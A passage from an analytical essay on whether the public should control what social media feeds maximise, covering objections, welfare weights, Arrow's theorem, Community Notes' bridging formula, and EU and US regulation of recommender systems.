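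To measure the waste, we would need to know how much of advertising only moves customers between rivals, and what the engineers and machines would otherwise be doing. We would also have to count the useful by-products. Lazar notes that Meta drove fundamental research in machine learning while developing its feed, and that the technology companies' profits helped pay for advances in computing.

Even if the waste is large, a public vote on what a feed maximises would do little about it. The same engineers would still be predicting behaviour, but to maximise a different score. Moving them to medicine or climate research would take public funding, taxes or public ownership. Social usefulness therefore supports public influence over investment, which Kasy also wants, more than it supports public control of ranking.

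### Who would hold the power instead

An elected government that controlled what people saw could use that control to win re-election. Aytac supports democratising these algorithms but rejects government control for this reason. Politicians have careers to protect and lobbyists to please, and he compares letting them govern public debate to letting a defendant choose the jury. Abuse would be hard to detect, because a small change to a ranking weight could bury criticism of the government and look like routine maintenance. This objection especially damages the argument from self-determination, since people can't govern themselves through elections if the winners control what voters hear.

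Aytac proposes giving the power to panels of randomly selected citizens, who can't seek re-election. Kasy also favours random selection and thinks a national vote every four years is not enough. Such panels would reduce the danger but not remove it, because a legislature would have to create them and could later weaken or abolish them.

Private owners can abuse the same power, and at least one has been accused of it. The disagreement is about which concentration of power is worse. A government answers to courts and elections, while a company's owner may answer to neither. But the large platforms have different owners, so a critic whose posts one platform demotes can still find an audience on another. A single public authority over all of them would remove that protection. People who think the owners share much the same interests will put less weight on this protection than people who expect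 them to compete.

The second objection is that ranking is speech. A newspaper editor who decides what goes on the front page expresses a judgement about what matters, and few democrats would let voters overrule it. A company that ranks posts could claim the same freedom.

However courts rule on this claim, the comparison between feeds and newspapers is imperfect. A newspaper's readers know that an editor chose the stories, and they can all see the same page. A feed mostly arranges other people's speech, differently for each person, using weights that nobody would recognise as an opinion, such as the 20 points X gives for copying a link.

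The objection is much stronger when an owner ranks posts to promote a cause, because the ranking then conveys a message. But this is also when people have most reason to worry about the owner's power. Supporters of democratic control can respond by limiting the powers they propose. Under Aytac's plan, a panel would have to justify its decisions in public, and constitutional courts could overturn any that restricted free speech unacceptably. Supporters can't escape the conflict by saying that ranking is merely technical, since they have already argued that it involves value judgements.

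A third doubt is that voters may not understand these systems or want to spend time on them. Kasy replies that citizens need to know what objective the system is set to maximise, what actions it can take, perhaps what data it uses, and how well it meets that objective. The code and the details of the neural network matter much less. For example, someone can have a sensible view on whether feeds should reward arguments without knowing how a model predicts them.

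This premise is right about broad aims but too optimistic about the numbers in the formula. Many people misread X's published penalty for reports, and a citizen who saw only the formula could easily vote for something they didn't want. They would do better with a forecast of results, such as how much more or less abuse, news and posts from friends a typical feed would contain under each option.

Aytac similarly suggests that citizens judge experts by whether a change has the promised effects, and watch opposing experts question each other. He also observes that the most complex algorithms are opaque to company directors too, so complexity is no special reason to exclude the public. But directors can hire and dismiss the experts who advise them, and a panel would need comparable power to be in the same position.

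Some critics doubt that better information would be enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that enthusiasts for citizens' panels idealise people's ability to reason calmly and disregard the conflict that politics consists of. If, as Kasy says, people disagree about the objective because their interests clash, a well-run discussion may not reduce their disagreement. It could still achieve the more modest aim of a decision that the losing side accepts.

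Aytac argues that people often support rules that would restrain their own habits. A smoker may want the next cigarette and still vote for a smoking ban. Voters might likewise choose a different feed from the one they have now, even though it already follows their behaviour. Consistent with this, Twitter users said they wanted fewer of the political posts that the ranking had picked for them.

### Competition, taxes and liability

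Economists have standard remedies for externalities, and none of them requires the public to run anything. If a factory pollutes a river, the government can tax the pollution or let the people downstream sue, and the owner still decides how to run the factory. Perhaps the same approach would work for feeds.

Competition is the least intrusive remedy, but it works better for some problems than others. Aytac opposes breaking up the large platforms because people value being able to reach everyone in one place, and because companies would still control the smaller networks. Bursztyn and colleagues add that more platforms wouldn't necessarily free people from the trap. Requiring platforms to connect with one another looks more promising, because a student could then leave Instagram without losing touch with friends who stayed.

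Competition gives people more of what they want for themselves, but it doesn't protect others from the effects. If readers enjoy hostile posts about the other party, rival feeds will compete to supply them. Aytac similarly fears that letting users buy ranking algorithms from an app store would split public debate into separate groups.

A tax could take account of harm to outsiders. Bursztyn and colleagues calculate that even a tax heavy enough to end all use of the platforms would have been an improvement for the students they studied. They don't recommend such a tax, because many people value the platforms and a shutdown is unrealistic. A smaller tax would help people who stay away but hurt those who remain, who would have fewer friends to talk to there. A company could also cancel the tax's effect by paying people to keep using the app.

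A tax on use also leaves the objective alone. To change what a feed maximises, the government would have to tax the harm itself, so that the company maximised

profit − (tax rate × measured harm)

A tax on harm might work for something countable, such as confirmed scam ads. For polarization or misinformation, officials would have to decide what counts as harm and how much each unit matters, which is the value judgement the tax was supposed to avoid. If an elected legislature set the rate, that would be a form of democratic control, although it would leave the engineering to the company. Kasy himself lists taxation among the outside pressures that could bring profit closer to social benefit, so the disagreement is partly about whether a tax alone would be enough.

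Liability works best when there is an identifiable victim and a provable loss, as with fraud. Meta expected its fines for scam ads to be far smaller than its revenue from them, which suggests that higher penalties could achieve a lot without anyone else choosing the company's objective. Lawsuits are much less suited to slight effects spread over millions of people, because no voter could prove in court that a feed had moved their opinions by a tenth of a standard deviation.

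Expert regulation avoids some of these difficulties but doesn't satisfy people who want self-determination. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) objects that technical standards and accountability procedures usually leave political choices to small circles of specialists and interest groups. Someone concerned only with welfare can accept this if the specialists choose well.

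### Whether algorithms are special

Nearly every large business makes choices that help some people and hurt others. A supermarket decides which farmers get shelf space, and a carmaker decides how much protection to give pedestrians. If Kasy's premises justify public control of a feed, they seem to justify public control of supermarkets and carmakers too. Many readers would take that as a sign that the argument is flawed.

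Kasy can accept the implication, because he wants more democracy throughout the economy. Anyone who doesn't share that aim needs a reason for democratic control that applies specifically to algorithms.

One possible reason is where the data comes from. Kasy's 2025 book compares collecting data for AI to the enclosure movement, in which landowners took over fields that villagers had shared. The comparison works well for language models, which companies trained on books and websites that other people wrote. It is less convincing for a feed that learns from clicks in the company's own app, since those records would not exist without the app. Both involve data externalities, where some people's data is used to draw conclusions about others, but insurers and lenders were doing this long before machine learning.

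Lazar offers a better reason. A ranking algorithm can shape the lives of millions, as laws, languages and social customs do, and it can also adapt to each person, as a matchmaker or broker does for a few clients. Nobody can rewrite laws, languages or customs overnight, but one person at the top of a company can change how billions of people encounter each other, without needing their cooperation. This also makes reform more practical than it is for most social structures, because it is clear who could make the change.

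Aytac bases the argument on the role of the largest feeds and search engines in democracy. Citizens use public debate to hold every other kind of power to account, including supermarkets, carmakers and governments. If a few owners control who is heard in that debate, the public is less able to hold those other powers to account.

Aytac's reason for democratic control supports a narrower conclusion than Kasy's. It applies to how the biggest platforms rank news and political argument, and Aytac limits his proposal to large social networks and search engines. His reason gives the public little claim to decide how Netflix orders its comedies or how a shop recommends shoes.

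## Combining many people's interests in one objective

Even if the public controlled how the biggest platforms rank news and political argument, people would want different things from the ranking. They would need a rule for combining their interests into one objective.

### Welfare weights

Economists call such a rule a social welfare function. Kasy writes it as F(V1, ..., Vn), where each V is a number for how well one person is doing, and F turns all n numbers into one judgement of how well society is doing. When a small change to a feed makes some people better off and others worse off:

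change in social welfare = Σ (welfare weight × gain or loss)

The sum covers everyone, and a person's welfare weight is how much F rises for each unit that person gains.

Suppose a platform has to put one of three items at the top of everyone's feed. Group A makes up 60% of users and group B 40%.

| Item | Value to A | Value to B | Population average | Value to the worse-off group | Total with B's weight doubled |
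|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.1 | 0.62 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.2 | 0.84 |

In the last column each member of B counts twice, so item X scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.62. X wins on the population average, Y wins if the platform looks only at the worse-off group, and Z wins if B's members count double. Better data wouldn't settle which rule to use, because all three use the same values.

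Changing the weights can never make Y win. X wins as long as a member of B counts for less than about 1.3 members of A, and Z wins above that. People who want the compromise need a different kind of rule. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) describes two. One maximises the benefit to whoever is worst off, which can make many people much worse off to help a few. The other maximises the total but limits how much anyone can lose. In the example, a minimum of 0.3 for each group would select Y.

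Kasy points out that we can also work backwards from a choice to the weights that would justify it. A platform that shows X acts as if a member of B counted for less than 1.3 members of A. He treats these implied weights as a measure of who has power. An engagement objective also implies weights. If B's members click half as often as A's members on posts they value equally, a feed that maximises clicks gives B's members half the weight, even if nobody intended it.

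These calculations assume that a score of 0.9 benefits a member of A as much as a member of B. People's choices show which item each person prefers, but not who enjoys their item more. Kasy describes two alternatives from philosophy. John Rawls compared people by resources such as income, health and civil rights, and Amartya Sen compared them by the options they really have. Resources and options are easier to compare than enjoyment, but a single change to a feed would hardly affect them.

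Personalisation removes some of the conflict. If the platform shows X to group A and Z to group B, everyone gets 0.9. But conflicts can return through the people who make the content. *Recommender Ecosystems*, a shorter version of the Google researchers' paper, gives an example in which five users prefer one creator, three prefer another, and a creator with fewer than four viewers quits. If everyone gets their favourite, the second creator leaves and that creator's three fans are left with the first. Both creators stay if the platform sends the second creator one of the first's five fans, chosen because they like both creators almost equally. That user and the first creator each lose a little, while the second creator's three fans gain a lot.

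### What Arrow's theorem rules out

To avoid comparing one person's benefit with another's, the public could ask everyone simply to rank the options. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this approach has a limit. With three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent order whatever rankings people submit.
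- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose a third of people rank the items X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y. Two-thirds then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X, so no item comes first.

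Preferences can still be combined under the theorem, but as Boutilier and colleagues explain, any rule without a dictator will do something unreasonable for some set of preferences. Engineers therefore have no correct rule to look up, and someone has to choose which failures to accept.

The problem is easier if we know how strongly people feel, which rankings omit. In the three-item example, group A ranks the items X, Y, Z and group B ranks them Z, Y, X. If Y were worth 0.85 to both groups instead of 0.5, the rankings would be the same and a majority vote would still pick X, although Y's average value would be far higher. Adding up everyone's values meets all four conditions, and Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only rules based on rankings.

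But adding up values requires comparing them between people, which rankings avoid. It also gives people a reason to exaggerate. A member of B who wants Z could report that X and Y are worth nothing. Boutilier and colleagues cite a related theorem that, except in simple settings, no rule can give everyone a reason to answer truthfully. They think this may matter less in practice, because people need a lot of information to lie effectively.

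### How Community Notes calculates agreement

Bridging, which some of the redesigned feeds used, rewards agreement between groups instead of adding up their benefits. In the example it would favour Y, the only item that both groups value. Its largest use so far is Community Notes, X's system for correcting misleading posts. Volunteers write notes, and other volunteers rate them "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

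Software works out who usually disagrees from the ratings alone, by fitting this formula to them:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i_u is how generous this rater usually is. The terms f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. X publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

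Suppose 90% of raters are at +1 on the scale and 10% are at −1, and μ + i_u is 0.3 for all of them. Everyone at +1 finds the first note helpful and everyone at −1 finds it unhelpful. The formula then gives 1 = 0.3 + i_n + f_n and 0 = 0.3 + i_n − f_n, so i_n is 0.2 and f_n is 0.5. Three-quarters of each side find the second note helpful, so its i_n is 0.45 and its f_n is 0. Only the second note qualifies. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), X used a majority rule until February 2022 that required 84% of raters to find a note helpful. Only the first note would have qualified under that rule, because 90% of all raters find it helpful and 75% find the second helpful.

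The software also pulls i_n towards zero when a note has few ratings, so that a handful of friends can't get a note published. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) calculates that a note with k ratings needs an average score, after allowing for viewpoint and generosity, of at least 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k). The second note, at 0.45, would therefore need 72 ratings, while a note at 0.60 would need 18.

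### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The notes seem mostly accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. Laprevotte also cites studies in which notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%.

But notes usually arrive late. They appear 26 hours after the post on average, while the half-life of reposts on X is about six hours, according to Bertani and colleagues. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a note attached within 12 hours cut reposts by about 50%, and one attached after about 48 hours by less than 10%.

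X published 91,670 (10.7%) of the 857,256 notes that people and AI programs wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. Meta, which runs a similar system, has published 6%. Some of the unpublished notes were presumably wrong or unnecessary, so a low share isn't necessarily a failure. A better test is how X treats posts that professional fact-checkers have found to be false. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* examined 894 such posts from around the 2024 European elections. Only 11.7% had a note or another warning label, and 68.8% showed no sign of any action by X.

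The requirement for many ratings explains part of the shortfall. Laprevotte reconstructed X's main scoring model and looked at unpublished notes that had passed every check except the one on i_n. About a third would pass that check too if they got enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Many will never get them, since 44% of the older notes in this group received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

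Laprevotte proposes also publishing a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes that X published earlier. In a test on past data, this added 35,945 notes to X's 91,670. When X asked randomly chosen users about the added notes, 85.8% of their ratings were favourable, compared with 90.8% for the notes X had published. The change would also make one kind of manipulation easier, since five established accounts working together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0%. Whether 39% more notes are worth that risk depends on how bad a misleading note is compared with a missing one, which the ratings don't measure.

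### Bland or majority-friendly results

Critics worry that a rule requiring agreement will favour subjects on which people already agree. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that X had published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) based the conclusion in its title on an analysis of 1.9 million notes and political data from 13 countries.

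This restraint may be part of why people trust the notes. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of data, found that notes appear to be widely trusted across the political spectrum but do poorly on polarising subjects, and attributed both results to the same design. A note that only one side accepts might persuade few people on the other. However, the design also means that a false claim can stay uncorrected because one side likes it.

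A second worry is that raters learn to follow the majority. In September 2022, X began basing permission to write notes on how often a person's ratings matched the final outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who stayed shifted towards the centre. Controversial subjects also attracted relatively fewer notes. The researchers suggest giving more influence to people whose ratings are consistent, even if they often disagree with the result.

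Bertani and colleagues saw a similar narrowing after X switched to bridging earlier that year, but interpret it more favourably, as a sign that contributors had begun to judge notes across party lines. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether people have become fairer or have learned to predict the winner. Both studies compare periods before and after a change, so something else may have caused the shift. Ten independent evaluators also judged 160 notes for Bertani and colleagues and rated those from the bridging period higher on average, but the difference could be due to chance.

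The result also depends on which disagreement the software measures. X places everyone on a single scale, which roughly matches left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second division, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second scale and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding the second scale to the formula wouldn't by itself get more of the latter published, because their i_n is low either way. X would have to decide whether agreement between left and right is enough, or whether people who trust institutions and people who don't must agree as well.

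### Who counts

Anyone defining a social welfare function must also decide whose interests to include. Kasy asks whether it should cover citizens, residents or all of humanity, and whether it should include future generations and animals. Boutilier and colleagues list users, creators, sellers, advertisers and outside organisations among the parties a recommender affects.

Counting non-users can change which item ranks first, even if everyone has equal weight. Suppose there is one non-user for every two users, and item X makes each non-user 0.3 worse off, perhaps by spreading a rumour about them. X is then worth 0.58 − 0.15 = 0.43 per user, which is less than Y's 0.50.

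Advertisers are harder to include, because one shop's extra sales may be a rival's lost ones. Children can't vote, and neither their clicks nor their stated wishes are a safe guide to what is good for them, so adults have to estimate their V. Boutilier and colleagues note that the function can also include the platform's own interests, but that conflicts may arise if the platform also designs the rule.

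Some people whose views a system is meant to count have little influence on its results. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that 20% of raters produce 80% of the ratings in Community Notes. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. The typical Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for the typical note overall, and there was no shortfall after adjusting for this difference. The formula treated Greek notes much like any others, but too few people were rating them.

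### Values that are hard to measure

People also care about things that no individual's satisfaction score would include. Stray and colleagues compiled a list of values for recommenders from earlier surveys of AI ethics, several philosophical traditions and research by the BBC. They then refined it with about 40 members of Partnership on AI. They discuss the values under five themes: usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse, and safety. For each value, they suggest measures and design changes.

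The values often conflict. One person's free expression can make others feel unsafe. Someone with an eating disorder may ask for dieting videos that are likely to harm them, and if the platform refuses, it protects their health but overrides their choice. Stray and colleagues don't rank the values, so a public body that adopted the whole list would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

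Some values are hard to measure. A survey could ask users whether they feel in control of their feed, but Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing still increased satisfaction. In other studies they cite, people didn't notice large effects from controls that worked. Other values apply to a society as a whole, not to any single post or person. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of groups who never see each other's views. This may matter for political arguments, but it doesn't matter if one group hears only electronic music and another only folk.

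Even "good for democracy" has several meanings. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (Hardy, Padó and colleagues, 2026) describes a news recommender that its operator, such as a newspaper, can adjust to suit any of four theories of democracy. The liberal theory favours articles close to a reader's existing views, while the participatory theory favours articles that challenge them. The deliberative theory emphasises balanced argument, and the critical theory emphasises marginalised voices. The software predicts the topic, tone, political leaning and framing of the article a reader would choose next. It then steers the search away from some of those features, with a probability that the operator sets. The tests used stored reading histories, so we don't know how the system would affect readers.

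Language models have made it much cheaper to score posts for values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model labels the basic human values that each post expresses. Users choose each value's weight, or the system learns the weights, and software ranks the posts by their combined scores. The formula is much like X's, with values in place of likes and replies.

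*Alexandria* (2025) tested this kind of labelling on 12 values, with 30 posts for each. The model correctly judged whether a value was present 81.2% of the time, and its ratings of how strongly a post expressed the value were closer to the average human rating than individual people's were. That accuracy may still be too low for rare values. If one post in ten expresses a value and the model is equally accurate whether or not the value is present, only about a third of the posts it flags will express that value. The labels also describe only what a post expresses, not how it affects readers. For example, a post expressing compassion for one side in a war may make readers angrier at the other.

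### Weights, limits or procedures

The confusion over X's penalty for reports suggests that the weights in a ranking formula are a poor subject for a direct public vote. Voters could more sensibly decide how much of one result they would give up for another, such as whether the small fall in polarization with the Add News feed was worth a slightly worse experience for users.

Limits are easier to understand and check. A public body could set a maximum share of scam ads, or a minimum benefit for each group, and let the company maximise what it likes within those limits. But a limit gives the company no reason to do better than the minimum. It also involves a trade-off, even if nobody states it. In the three-item example, requiring at least 0.3 for each group means showing Y instead of X, which lowers the average from 0.58 to 0.50. People should know the size of that trade-off before they choose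 the limit.

For values that nobody can measure well, the public may have to settle for choosing a procedure, such as who judges the posts and how much the judges must agree. Community Notes works this way, with X leaving raters to decide what makes a note helpful. But the outcome also depends on parts of the procedure such as the 0.40 threshold, the single scale of viewpoints and the reward for agreeing with the result. If the public chose the raters but X controlled the threshold, X would still largely decide how many corrections people see.

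## Steering by law and regulators

A legislature can change what a platform maximises without running the platform. It can require the company to explain its ranking or offer users another feed, forbid the use of some data, or change how much money a given result brings in. Occasionally a public authority sets the result itself.

| Tool | Example | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | EU duty to state the main ranking factors | The whole objective |
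| A compulsory alternative | EU duty to offer a feed without profiling | The objective of the default feed |
| A ban on certain inputs | California's limits on personalised feeds for minors | What to maximise with the remaining data |
| A duty to reduce harm | EU duty to assess and reduce systemic risks | How to reduce the harm, if the regulator is satisfied |
| A tax | Maryland's tax on digital advertising | The whole objective, with less to gain from ads |
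| Direct instruction | US settlement on Meta's housing ads; China's recommendation rules | Whatever the instruction leaves open |

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, combines several of these tools. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces those duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

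### Explaining the ranking

Article 27 of the Act requires platforms to state in their terms which factors matter most in their recommendations, and why. It doesn't require them to publish the weight given to each factor, so TikTok can tell users that time spent watching generally counts for more than account settings without saying whether it counts for slightly more or a hundred times more.

The largest platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined how auditors checked the duty to let users choose between feeds. The accounting firm EY, which inspected Facebook for Meta's audit, found the control "directly and easily accessible", but a Dutch court disagreed. According to the study, the auditors also overlooked how people experience such controls, including whether they understand them or notice any change in what they see.

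The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, as Lexology PRO's *TikTok to challenge categorically false DSA addictive design findings* reports. The fine concerned X's paid verification badges, its advertisement archive and researchers' access to data, not its ranking. X disclosed more than Article 27 requires when it published its weights eight months later.

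### A feed without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which means analysing someone's personal data to predict things like their interests or behaviour. In 2023 Meta began letting Europeans limit Reels and Stories to people they follow, newest first, while TikTok offered a "For You" feed of videos popular locally and around the world (The Star's *Europe is cracking down on Big Tech* (2023)). TikTok's alternative ignores the viewer's history but can still favour whatever gets the most engagement. The requirement also covers advertising, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), because the software that selects ads is a recommender system too.

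The most detailed ruling on this duty came from a national court. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025 because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed. On 2 October the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice of feed when they moved to another part of the app or reopened it (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). Meta also had to make the option easy to find. The judges reasoned that making people choose repeatedly wears them down, and that control over one's sources of information matters especially before an election.

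The Dutch election took place that same month, before Meta made the changes. The court had given Meta two weeks, but Meta said it needed at least six to twelve months, and an appeal court granted a postponement (Bits of Freedom, 2025). Meta introduced the new controls on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users didn't get them until at least mid-March, according to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026). In March the appeal court upheld the ruling and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, roughly half an hour of Meta's worldwide revenue. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

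The order covers only the Netherlands. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, has filed a complaint that YouTube also makes its option hard to reach. Fabbri notes that the Commission has issued no official interpretation of "easily accessible".

Little public evidence shows how many Europeans switch. In August 2025 the Commission was still inviting bids for research into how often people choose a feed without profiling. In a 2024 YouGov poll published by a campaign group, 61% of respondents wanted feeds based on behavioural profiling turned off (People vs Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender*), but answering a poll takes less effort than finding a setting. About a quarter of the Americans in the 2023 experiment on X had been using the chronological feed, which X shows as a tab at the top of the screen. In Meta's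 test of hidden like counts, very few people changed the setting themselves, which suggests that defaults matter even more.

The Dutch ruling makes a user's choice of feed last but leaves the profiled feed as the default. Even if it works perfectly, it doesn't change the feeds of people who don't switch, or how those feeds affect everyone else.

### Forbidding certain data

The Digital Services Act also bans platforms from targeting ads using profiling based on sensitive data, such as religion, health or sexual orientation, and from showing minors any ads based on profiling. TikTok responded by ending personalised ads for Europeans aged 13 to 17, according to Verdict's *TikTok announces new features to appease EU Digital Services Act*. It can still show them ads that aren't based on profiling.

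California applied a similar idea to feeds. Its Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, signed in September 2024, requires a parent's consent before a platform gives a minor an "addictive feed". With some exceptions, the law defines this as a feed that selects or orders other users' posts based on information about the viewer or their device. New York passed a similar law the same year.

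These laws limit the data a platform can use but don't change what its feed is set to maximise. A platform could comply by showing every teenager the posts that got the most clicks that day. It would still be maximising engagement, though less precisely, and that may or may not be better for teenagers.

California's restriction currently protects only users a platform knows are minors. From January 2027, companies must take reasonable steps to work out which users are minors. The law should then cover far more teenagers, and adults may have to prove their age.

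### Whether a ranking is speech

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and X, sued to stop the California law. It argued that the law unconstitutionally limits companies' ability to speak to children through their algorithms (The Star's *California limits on 'addictive' social media feeds for children largely upheld* (2025)).

The US Supreme Court had partly accepted this kind of argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority wrote that a company expresses itself when it applies its own content standards to a feed, much as an editor does, and that a government may not interfere just to get the balance of opinion it prefers. But the majority said it was not deciding about feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave.

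Real feeds respond to users' behaviour and also apply the platform's own view of what deserves attention. X, for example, scores posts on predicted likes, based on users' behaviour, and has a rule against posts written to solicit replies.

In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, declined to block the restriction on feeds. It held in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* that some personalised feeds may be expressive, depending on the facts of each. NetChoice, a trade group, hadn't shown that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed the constitutional ones. The court also ruled that NetChoice couldn't bring this claim for its members, because individual companies would have to take part (Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice LLC v. Bonta*). NetChoice did win its challenge to a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. Google, Meta and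 TikTok brought their own suits two months later.

The privacy group EPIC, which filed briefs supporting California, stressed in *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* that NetChoice had offered little evidence about what its members' feeds express. To win, a company may therefore have to explain in court how its feed ranks content. Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice's Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the same appeals court also lifted much of an injunction against a separate California law on the design of services for children.

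Under the distinction in *Moody*, a company that simply gives people whatever they are likely to click on has a weaker claim to protection than an owner who ranks posts to promote a cause. American legislators therefore have more freedom to restrict engagement ranking than political favouritism. They would probably also struggle to require a particular replacement for engagement ranking, such as a feed that promotes reliable news, because that would mean choosing which speech people see.

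Companies that call their rankings speech risk losing legal protection for them. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a different federal appeals court considered the death of a ten-year-old girl who had attempted a choking "challenge" after TikTok recommended a video of it. The court reasoned from *Moody* that if recommendations are TikTok's own speech, Section 230 doesn't protect TikTok from a lawsuit over them.

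### A duty to reduce harm

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require the largest platforms to assess each year whether their design, including their recommenders, contributes to risks such as harm to elections, public health, minors or people's mental well-being. The platforms must then reduce those risks. They can choose how, as long as the steps they take are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

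The Commission has used these duties against features that keep people in an app. In February 2026 it preliminarily found TikTok in breach over infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it, and its screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram.

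On 6 November 2026 the European Commission addressed the ranking itself, preliminarily finding TikTok's "For You" feed in breach of the Digital Services Act. TikTok recommends more videos about sadness, isolation or body image the more someone engages with them, and *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes this repetition as potentially harmful. Officials said they had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, according to reporting by The Record summarised in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). The officials chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules.

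The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and to give more weight to what people explicitly say they want (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). In the formula from the 2021 leak, TikTok would have to set V(playtime), the value of viewing time, to zero. Suppose a like is worth 1 and a second of viewing 0.004:

| Video | Chance of a like | Expected viewing | Score with viewing time | Score without it |
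|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme dieting | 0.02 | 40 seconds | 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Cooking | 0.05 | 15 seconds | 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11 | 0.05 |

If the ranking ignores viewing time, the cooking video comes first. That would help someone who lingers on dieting videos without liking them, but not someone who also likes them. The change would not alter TikTok's launch metrics, and if those still rewarded time spent, engineers could adjust the remaining weights to recover much of the lost viewing time.

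TikTok's risk report shows how little a regulator can learn from a company's own assessment. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that TikTok rates all "online engagement risks" as a single category, at medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Its main safeguard is software that avoids showing similar videos in a row, but TikTok doesn't disclose in the report how much repetition it allows. As evidence for the lower rating, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that those figures don't cover permitted videos that do harm through repetition.

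TikTok calls the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". It can reply before the Commission makes a final decision, so this case does not yet require any company to stop using viewing time. In response to the February findings, the law firm Slaughter and May asked whether the Commission may legitimately force a redesign that could destroy a platform's value to creators and advertisers, and what it would have to prove first. Experiments on feeds have found small average effects, and some changes meant to help made people feel worse. The Commission would have a much stronger case if it tested a feed that does not use viewing time on a random group of users, including teenagers, and published how they fared.

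A proposed law would make part of this duty explicit for children. The Commission introduced the EU KIDS Act in September 2026, and it still needs the approval of the European Parliament and member states. It would bar children under 13 from having accounts and set a minimum age of 15 for opening one independently (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). It would also stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, according to Bot Mutiny. Because of the word "solely", a company that gave 99% of the weight to engagement and 1% to a survey would technically comply.

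The proposal also overlaps with existing EU duties to protect minors and with the planned Digital Fairness Act, which would target many of the same design practices (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*).

### Verdicts over harm to young users

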